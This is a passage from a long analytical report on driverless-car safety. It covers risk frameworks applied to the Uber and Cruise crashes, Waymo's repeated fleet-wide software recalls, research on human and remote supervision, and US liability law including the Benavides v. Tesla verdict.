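Macrae (2022) reanalysed the public reports on the Uber crash in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, looking for causes beyond the software. The resulting framework, summarised in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), lists five sources of risk. The Cruise crash also fits the framework fairly well.

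| Source of risk | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the parts and safeguards fit together | One distracted person was the main safeguard once Volvo's braking was off | The car could move before remote staff had assessed the scene |
| Organisational: how the company manages its work | Supervisors rarely checked camera footage | Remote contractors' knowledge of the dragging didn't promptly reach the crisis team |
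| Technological: what the equipment and software can do | Each new classification erased the object's history | The software misclassified the impact and lost the pedestrian |
| Epistemic: what people know or fail to anticipate | The design made no provision for jaywalking as a goal | Some staff regarded the scenario as too far-fetched to plan for |
| Cultural: shared attitudes to risk | Safety policies existed but staff applied them sporadically | Managers had an "us versus them" attitude to regulators |

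The framework can't show which cause mattered most, and its headings are broad enough to fit almost any accident. It still helps investigators avoid stopping at the first explanation. An attentive safety driver, Volvo's emergency braking or software that retained Herzberg's path would each probably have prevented her death or made the impact much milder. Her death therefore had no single cause, although the courts punished only the driver.

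Investigators haven't published enough about Waymo's internal decisions to include them in the comparison. Waymo's known response to its crash compares well with Cruise's. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the stationary car to the kerb, and Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day. After the San Francisco crash, a bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors did.

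### Why cases can't give a rate

Uber's earlier record would have given little warning of the Tempe crash. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. They had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Those counts couldn't show that the software erased its record of a pedestrian's movements, or that its emergency response depended on an operator who might not be watching the road.

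Cruise said the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A table of crash rates would count it as one serious injury and would not show that the car had stopped and then started moving again. Only the reconstruction revealed a weakness that could affect all 950 recalled cars.

Three investigated crashes can't show whether one company's cars are safer than another's, or than human drivers. Investigators choose crashes because they are severe, unusual or prominent in the news, and they don't reconstruct the trips on which the same software avoided a crash. One pedestrian injury in five million miles is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million.

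A developer can still use a single case to decide which events to count. Uber could have searched its logs for every object that its software reclassified several times in a few seconds, and Cruise could have searched for every time a car moved off after a collision without waiting for a person. These events are probably much more common than deaths, so a company could estimate their frequency before anyone is killed.

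## Failures shared by a whole fleet

Since late 2025 Waymo has recalled its cars for driving past stopped school buses, into deep water and into closed freeway lanes. None of these dangerous behaviours had yet killed anyone. Each time, Waymo updated the fleet or restricted where it could drive, but some of its cars later made the same kind of mistake.

In an ordinary recall, a carmaker often estimates that only some of the recalled vehicles have the faulty part. Waymo's cars share their driving software, so Waymo reports in its filings that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect. A single flaw also affects more cars as the fleet grows. A software recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, according to NHTSA (2025), and one in June 2026 covered 3,871.

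### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed as they should, then drove on too early.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August 2025. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way. The feature had not caused this problem before, so testing the new predictions alone might not have revealed it.

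The first known case came on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December and reported no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a news report about a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025)). Because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week, the agency thought there had very likely been other cases. The school district in Austin documented 19, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

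On 20 November the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused. By 1 December, two weeks after Waymo finished the update, the district had counted a 20th violation (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)).

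Waymo linked only 12 citations to the flaw it recalled, fewer than the Austin district alone had counted. Some of the other violations probably had different causes, which the update would not necessarily fix. One on 12 January 2026 does seem to have had a different cause. The car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. It drove on after the assistant wrongly answered no, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

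On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a remedy worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the date Waymo reported finishing the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

This shows that the update didn't solve the problem, though it may still have helped. The flaw had been widespread for only two months before the update, while the period afterward was several times longer and the fleet's weekly mileage roughly doubled. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though schools close for the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it.

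### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The error was more in planning than in perception. A recall filed in May covered 3,791 vehicles and two generations of the driving system.

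As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted the cars' operational design domain. From the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Three weeks later, the final remedy was still under development, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

In May, despite the restrictions, two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reported that Waymo then paused service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. Until then, the company had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service.

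This kind of restriction works only if the company knows in advance where water will collect, and a downpour can flood a street within minutes. It is also unclear whether the Atlanta cars were on the faster roads that the restriction covered. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) listed flooding among recent problems with autonomous vehicles in California, but gave no details linking it to the same flaw.

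### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with road works began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified closures and responded to them.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active road works. Better information about planned closures was apparently not enough, because the software could still fail to recognise the works or prioritise avoiding another hazard. A passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up in a construction zone in May and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction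 zone incidents*).

Waymo halted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. Its software update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made remote helpers better able to assist a car that had entered a zone. The company began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all 3,871 cars had the update by 29 June. It resumed freeway rides for the public at the end of July.

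On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). The patrol cars were running a traffic break, in which police slow all traffic behind them. Potter describes video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

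The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) hasn't said that the traffic break was in one, so the improvement may not have applied.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents came after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five markets that had them (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin) but continued freeway tests with people behind the wheel.

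Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One again concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the cars for this on 6 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* quotes the company calling both recalls "standard steps" as it expands into more complex driving.

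### How a fleet can be safe on average and still fail

When CBS News asked Waymo about the school buses, the company replied that its cars had a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers. Waymo's good record and its repeated failures are compatible, because the overall rate adds up very different situations:

injury crashes = sum over all situations of (encounters × chance of an error × chance that the error injures someone)

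A very rare driving situation barely affects this sum, even if the cars handle it badly. Waymo's record to June 2026 is about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.78 for the human benchmark. Over 4 million miles a week, that would mean 2.7 injury crashes a week for a fleet at Waymo's rate and 15.1 for human drivers.

Suppose this fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and wrongly passes 50 of them, and that one wrongful pass in 1,000 injures a child. The fleet's weekly injury total would rise only from 2.7 to 2.75. Nobody could detect the failure from that change, yet it would injure about two children in a school year. Even if the cars passed all 1,000 buses, the total would be 3.7, still about 75% below the human figure.

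The lack of collisions so far is not very reassuring either. School districts in Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 wrongful passes by early December 2025. Even if each pass had an 11% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 26 did. The real risk is probably much lower, since Waymo's software was still checking for children as the cars drove past, but 26 passes are too few to show that.

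A more useful comparison is how often Waymo's cars and human drivers wrongly pass a stopped bus. Human drivers do it too, and five passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's Safety Board considered human rates before deciding on the recall, but the filing doesn't give them, so the public can't tell who does it more often.

### Fast updates, incomplete repairs

Waymo can repair its fleet much faster than an ordinary carmaker, which depends on owners to bring in their cars. But its repairs did not end the problems.

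| Hazard | Vehicles recalled | First event in the filing | Remedy on every car | Next publicly known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | 17 November 2025 | By 1 December 2025 |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 (interim) | By 22 May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

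The delay came mostly from finding the cause and preparing a remedy, since installing the updates took only about two weeks. Waymo also seems to have aimed each repair at the cause it had just found, although the same dangerous behaviour could have other causes. Better information about planned closures, for example, doesn't stop a car from swerving into a closed lane to avoid another hazard.

It is also hard to confirm that a repair has worked. Suppose a fleet wrongly enters one in every 1,000 closures it meets. If an update changed nothing, the fleet would still have about a 61% chance of getting through its next 500 closures without an error, and the company could easily mistake that for success. To show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1 in 10,000, the fleet would have to handle about 30,000 closures without an error. The fleet meets none of these closures while the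 company keeps it off freeways, so the company has to rely on simulation and on test cars with safety drivers.

That arithmetic also makes it hard to tell from the November incidents how much the June update helped. Three cars entered one closure, compared with seven on 18 May, but outsiders don't have a count of the closures that Waymo's cars handled correctly.

Releasing software gradually is a partial safeguard, since a company can halt a bad release before it reaches every car. But this works best for errors that show up often. Waymo's August 2025 release took until mid-September to reach most of its fleet, and the first known error with a school bus came after that. Gradual release also delays repairs, so cars still waiting for one keep the old flaw. Waymo received its last citation linked to the recalled bus flaw on 14 November, while the repair was still reaching the fleet.

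Restricting the cars is often more reliable than repairing them. A car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. The Austin district's request followed the same logic, since cars that don't run during school hours meet few school buses. Waymo would have lost some business in one city for a few hours a day. The violations continued after the update, so the request looks reasonable in hindsight.

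Shared software also makes repeated mistakes easier to notice and correct. When seven Waymo cars made the same mistake in one night, the company's safety committee met the next day. If seven human drivers drove into road works in seven different cities, they would attract little attention, and nobody could correct the habits of all other drivers.

### When one event stops many cars

The failures with buses, floods and road works recurred as individual cars met the same kind of situation. A fleet can also fail all at once when a single event affects many cars.

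This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote helper to confirm this. Waymo later explained that so many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

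Hubbard counted an average of about one stop with remote help a minute in California. Suppose a company has staff to answer 20 requests a minute, and a power cut makes 400 cars each send one request within five minutes. The staff will have answered 100 by then, and the last of the other 300 cars will wait another 15 minutes. Each request was reasonable, and testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

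Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need less help crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out. This shortens the queue for help but removes a check that might catch an error. Adding staff would keep the check, but most of the new staff would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Lost connections can have a similar effect. In 2022, dozens of Cruise robotaxis stopped in San Francisco's streets after losing contact with the company's servers. Crowds can also cause problems. According to CBS News, Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during the city's Fourth of July fireworks.

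Stopping is usually much less dangerous than driving into a work zone at speed. But the minimal risk condition is designed for one car in trouble, and it is less safe when hundreds of cars enter it at the same time. A fire engine can drive around one stopped taxi, but it may not get through a city where taxis are blocking many junctions.

### Attacks on a fleet

An attacker who gained control of a company's update system could in principle put malicious software in every car. This risk is hypothetical for driverless fleets, but related attacks have affected other vehicles. In 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek slowed a Jeep to a crawl on a highway by hacking into its entertainment system over the internet. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2022, false orders sent dozens of Yandex taxis, all with human drivers, to the same part of Moscow and caused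 a traffic jam.

The Jeep demonstration showed that attackers can remotely reach a car's controls through a weakness that many cars share, though the researchers took over only one car. The Moscow attack involved many vehicles, but the attackers did not reach their controls. Taking over a driverless fleet would require reaching the controls of many vehicles, and neither case shows how likely that is.

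Developers can limit the danger by signing their updates cryptographically, so that cars reject software from anyone else. That protection fails if an attacker steals the signing key or alters the software before the company signs it. Remote assistance is a less powerful target because helpers advise the car and don't steer it, although in Austin one wrong answer sent a car past a school bus. An attacker could also leave many cars standing in the road without controlling their driving, by cutting them off from their servers or flooding the helpers with false requests.

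## How well people supervise driving systems

One safeguard against flawed driving software is a person who can step in. That might be a driver or safety driver at the wheel, a remote assistant, or a passenger, police officer or firefighter who happens to be there. These interventions prevent some crashes. In Waymo's 2019 road tests, safety drivers took over in 29 cases where simulation predicted a contact if they had not.

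### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the main difficulty with human supervision. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they still rely on people to watch the system and take over when it fails, because they couldn't automate those tasks. Operators then lose the skills they no longer practise, and they need those skills most when something unusual has happened.

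Driving systems become harder to supervise as they improve. The owner of a car that makes a serious error every 100 miles soon learns to expect errors, but if the car makes one every 50,000 miles, a typical American driver would wait almost four years for the first. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

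People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a blank dial in one-second steps, and to respond when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and more than a quarter after that. Someone supervising a reliable automated car has a similar task, because they too are watching for rare events, but a road is more interesting than a blank dial, so the percentages don't carry over to driving.

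### Taking over in time

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers need to take back control. Twenty-six people rode in a simulated car at 70 mph, and the car prompted them to resume driving when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and tended to take longer if they had been reading. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

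People respond faster in an emergency. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. In most such experiments, the car sounds an alarm or shows a warning. Someone supervising a Level 2 system may get no warning, because the software doesn't detect its own mistake.

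Drivers may fail to intervene even when they are watching the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Trent Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for about 30 minutes, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its path. Twenty-one people, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Many drivers apparently expected the car to avoid the object.

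In an IIHS study published in 2024, 14 volunteers drove a Tesla on ordinary roads for more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but still did other things between warnings. That year IIHS also rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems, judging one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Its researchers found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, beyond the benefit of features such as automatic emergency braking.

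Trained safety drivers should supervise the car better than ordinary owners, since watching it is their job, but the case of the Uber safety driver in Tempe shows that this isn't guaranteed.

### Sixteen crashes with a supervisor on board

Avride, which offers robotaxi rides through Uber in Dallas, keeps an operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company on 6 May after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin (*ODI Resume*, 2026). In every crash, the software was driving and an operator was supervising. Videos show Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked a lane. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury. According to KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026), only one report mentioned an operator trying to intervene.

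Avride told Carrier Management (2026) that its cars were mostly moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events. That may be true of some crashes, but an operator should find it easier to intervene at low speed, and other drivers' actions don't explain why a car hits a skip.

The company recalled the software on all 223 of its vehicles in August. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) states that the cars could move sideways towards another vehicle so abruptly that the operator had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". A car drifting sideways at one metre per second will hit a vehicle one metre away in one second. Few people, even attentive ones, could recognise and correct the error in that time.

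Avride finished correcting the software on 27 April, before the investigation opened. It then added a collision warning for the operator, which had reached 60% of the fleet by 8 August. The warning will help only if it detects conflicts the driving software misses, early enough for the operator to react. The recall report gives no test results for it.

These crashes aren't enough to estimate how often supervisors fail, because Avride hasn't published how many errors its operators caught. The number of events is also unclear, because Avride's filing refers to 21 incidents while NHTSA counted 16 crashes.

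### Asking a remote assistant

Remote assistants avoid the problem of watching for hours while nothing happens. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents don't continuously monitor any car. They answer requests from the software, so they have to understand an unfamiliar scene in seconds.

The car's software starts the exchange by sending a question or a proposed plan, along with a view of the scene. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. The software then checks the advice against what the car's sensors detect and decides whether to follow it. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of a blocked pickup area, where the agent might suggest two lane changes to get around the queue. If something is in the way, the car is supposed to wait, whatever the agent suggested.

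In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates. Most companies rule this out. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can control its trucks remotely. Markey had written to seven companies in February 2026, and their replies are the most detailed public evidence on remote assistance. The table combines these replies with the delays that Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

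| Company | Where agents work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Zoox | United States | Up to 333 | No |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
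| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140, at worst 500 | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |

Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The delay matters less when the agent only gives advice. At 25 mph, a car travels 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. If the agent takes five seconds to read and answer a question, the car could travel 56 metres. The software therefore has to drive safely while it waits, even if the connection adds no delay.

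Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026 for about 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Most cars need no help at any given moment. At Waymo's weekly mileage and the rate of stops in its later California filings, each agent would have handled fewer than two stops an hour, in addition to requests that don't involve a stop. The staffing looks adequate for an ordinary day but much less so for a power cut.

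About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo told Markey in its letter that a US team handles collisions and other complex events. Its agents train on recordings of real events and must qualify separately for each type of request. They requalify every six months and immediately lose their certification after a mistake. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

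These procedures seem sensible, but the letters give no figures for how often agents answer wrongly. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often agents intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, although its California filings partly reveal it. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none, while Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential.

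### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was travelling east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, in daylight and on a dry road. A school bus had stopped on the other side of the undivided road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, though none hit anyone.

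The software had stopped correctly, so in this case asking a human agent made the outcome worse. Investigators haven't yet determined why the agent answered "No". The software update in Waymo's school-bus recall wasn't meant to fix this error.

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this, and the case does show that the protection can fail. Waymo's letter describes software that refuses an unsafe path, such as one a cyclist is about to enter. A wrong statement about a bus's signals may be harder for the software to reject, because the road ahead can look clear until a child steps out.

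Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The connection seems unlikely to be the main cause, because the car was standing still, the agent was in the United States, and a quarter-second delay would hardly matter when the bus stayed in place with its stop arms out.

An outside audit of procedures didn't prevent the error either. TÜV SÜD had audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best-practice guide.

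### Stopping or moving a car on the scene

Passengers have little control over a driverless car. A Waymo passenger can call the company or press a button to make the car pull over, but the software determines where it stops. In a case reported in January 2025, a Waymo kept circling an Arizona car park while its passenger, Mike Johns, asked a support agent on the phone to stop it.

Police officers and firefighters can call the company too. They may also be able to drive the car away once the software has disengaged, unless it has no steering wheel, like Tesla's Cybercab.

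Emergency crews sometimes can't wait for a company to respond. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters broke the window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it from driving over their hoses. Video described by the Dallas Observer shows a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin after the attack on 1 March 2026. It is unclear whether the delay harmed anyone. Austin's public dashboard of autonomous vehicle incidents had recorded 31 for the year by mid-May.

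A California law that took effect in July 2026, AB 1777, requires companies to give emergency services a dedicated phone line. When emergency officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This should keep more cars from arriving, but it doesn't move a car that is stuck there.

Tesla's remote driving is meant for that situation. Its staff can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly so, and the software limits their speed to 10 mph. This could clear a road faster than sending someone out, but also creates a channel that an attacker could try to use. Aurora avoids that danger by refusing to build such a channel, so a truck that can't move itself has to wait for someone to come.

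Another California bill, SB 1246, would require companies to send a technician whenever a car can't be recovered remotely. According to CalMatters, the state would have until July 2028 to set guidelines for how quickly the technician should arrive. The legislature passed the bill and sent it to the governor, according to the office of its author, Senator Dave Cortese.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

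Researchers have tested driver monitoring more than any other remedy. It can make people look at the road, which would have helped in Tempe. But in the experiments by Victor and colleagues, more than a quarter of drivers crashed while looking straight at the danger. It is hard to tell from a camera image whether a driver is ready to overrule the car.

Staffing limits don't appear to have been tested. One version of SB 1246 would have required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every five passenger vehicles, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another set the ratio at one to three, which Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticises as arbitrary. If all 3,000 of Waymo's cars were in service, a ratio of one to five would require 600 agents instead of about 70.

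Extra agents would shorten the queue of cars waiting for help in a power cut, but most would be idle on an ordinary day, and bored people supervise poorly. Limiting how long cars may wait for an answer would address the problem more directly and reward companies for building cars that need less help.

A second check might have caught the wrong answer in Austin. Suppose the software is 95% sure that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. After one agent answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is

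(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%

The agent is far more reliable than most people would be, but a car that always followed its answers would pass an active school bus in more than a quarter of these cases. How much a second agent would help depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| Answers the car has received | Chance that the signals are active |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
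| One "No" | 28% |
| Two "No" answers from agents whose errors are independent | 0.8% |
| Two "No" answers, if the second agent repeats half of the first one's errors | 16% |

Two agents looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake. The second agent should therefore see a different camera view or a later image, and shouldn't know the first agent's answer.

The car could also stay stopped whenever its sensor readings conflict with the agent's judgment about a danger this serious. Near a school bus, that would usually mean a short wait. Elsewhere, the car could block an ambulance because its software has mistaken a parked van for something else, so the rule would need a way to end the wait, such as asking a second agent. No company has published a test of either remedy. Companies could test both safely by replaying recorded encounters and counting how often the car would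 have left too early or waited unnecessarily.

Companies can also put safety drivers back in their cars while they fix a known problem. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have done this when Austin's school district asked it to stop operating around school bus hours. The drivers would probably have done this job well, because they would have known which error to expect and could have kept a foot on the brake while the car waited beside the bus.

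## Who pays and who answers for a crash

A crash involving a driverless car raises three separate legal questions: who compensates the injured person, who was at fault in civil law, and whether anyone committed a crime. An insurer, for example, may have to pay even if nobody was careless, and a careless company may owe damages without having committed a crime.

Suppose a driverless taxi drives between the cones into a closed lane at night and hits a road worker, breaking her pelvis. Her medical bills, lost pay and pain amount to $600,000 in damages. The taxi company wrote the software, runs the fleet, and had updated the cars a few months earlier after a similar incident. A traffic-control contractor had put out too few warning signs, and a court would assign it 20% of the fault. In the United States and Germany, workplace insurance would probably cover the worker's treatment and part of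 her wages straight away. Liability law determines who pays for the rest and whether the workplace insurer can get its money back.

### Two kinds of claim in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law. The worker's first option is a negligence claim. She has to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. A human driver who steered through a row of cones would almost certainly lose such a case. Software can't be negligent because it is not a legal person, so she has to show that the company was careless, for example by sending cars back to work zones before it had good evidence that the update worked. In Texas, the owner of the driving system counts as the car's operator under traffic law. That could help her, because breaking a traffic rule is often evidence of negligence.

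Her second option is to claim that the car was defective. Florida courts use two tests for a defect, according to *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups filed in support of Tesla. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Most people would expect a taxi to stay out of a coned-off lane. Under the risk-utility test, the worker has to show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the danger, and that the car was not reasonably safe without it.

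Her experts might propose that the cars slow down at any sign of road works. If the fleet passes 100,000 work zones a year, each slowdown adds 20 seconds to the trip, and if an hour of travel is worth $30, the change costs about $17,000 a year. If it prevents one injury like hers every five years, it saves $120,000 a year, so leaving it out looks unreasonable.

The company holds nearly all the data for that calculation. Her experts would need its logs, its count of work zones and probably its simulator to show that the slower car would have avoided her without causing new crashes behind it. They also couldn't show a jury a faulty line of code, because a neural network doesn't have one. If their work costs $250,000, her lawyer would be spending that for an even chance of winning $600,000, or $300,000 on average. If her injury were a broken wrist worth $60,000, the case would cost more than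 she could win, and she would depend on the company's willingness to settle.

Florida judges a product by the state of technical knowledge when it was made. Software updates make this rule hard to apply, because a car built in 2024 may run software released last week.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Few juries have applied these tests to driving software. A federal jury did so in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about driver assistance.

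On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Enhanced Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph while pressing the accelerator. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Mint's *Blow to Elon Musk as US court refuses to scrap $243 million*, McGee testified that he had believed the car would brake if it detected an obstacle.

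The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do.

In August 2025 the jury set compensation at $129 million and found Tesla 33% responsible. In Florida a defendant generally pays only its own share, so Tesla owes about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides this into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, meant to punish and deter. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had settled separately.

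Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the appeals court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September, Curley's (2026) *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* reported that the plaintiffs had urged the court to keep the verdict. The appeal appears to be pending.

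The size of any cut depends on which compensation figure the court multiplies by three to set the limit. If it uses Tesla's share, the limit is about $128 million and Tesla's total bill falls to about $170 million. If it uses the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the bill stays the same.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the three safeguards were not industry custom in 2019, that ordinary buyers didn't expect them, and that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and rear-end crashes. It also fears that companies will leave out helpful features if adding one exposes them to claims that they should have added more. The argument about custom is weakened by the system General Motors had been selling since 2017, which watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways, showing that at least two of the safeguards were feasible.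 The argument about causation is stronger, because McGee was pressing the accelerator and might have crashed without Autopilot. The jury had to decide whether he would have looked away for so long if he hadn't trusted the car to brake.

The road-works crash has no driver like McGee to bear two-thirds of the blame, so a driverless-car company would probably bear most or all of it. The company also can't defend itself by saying it warned the user, because the worker never used the car.

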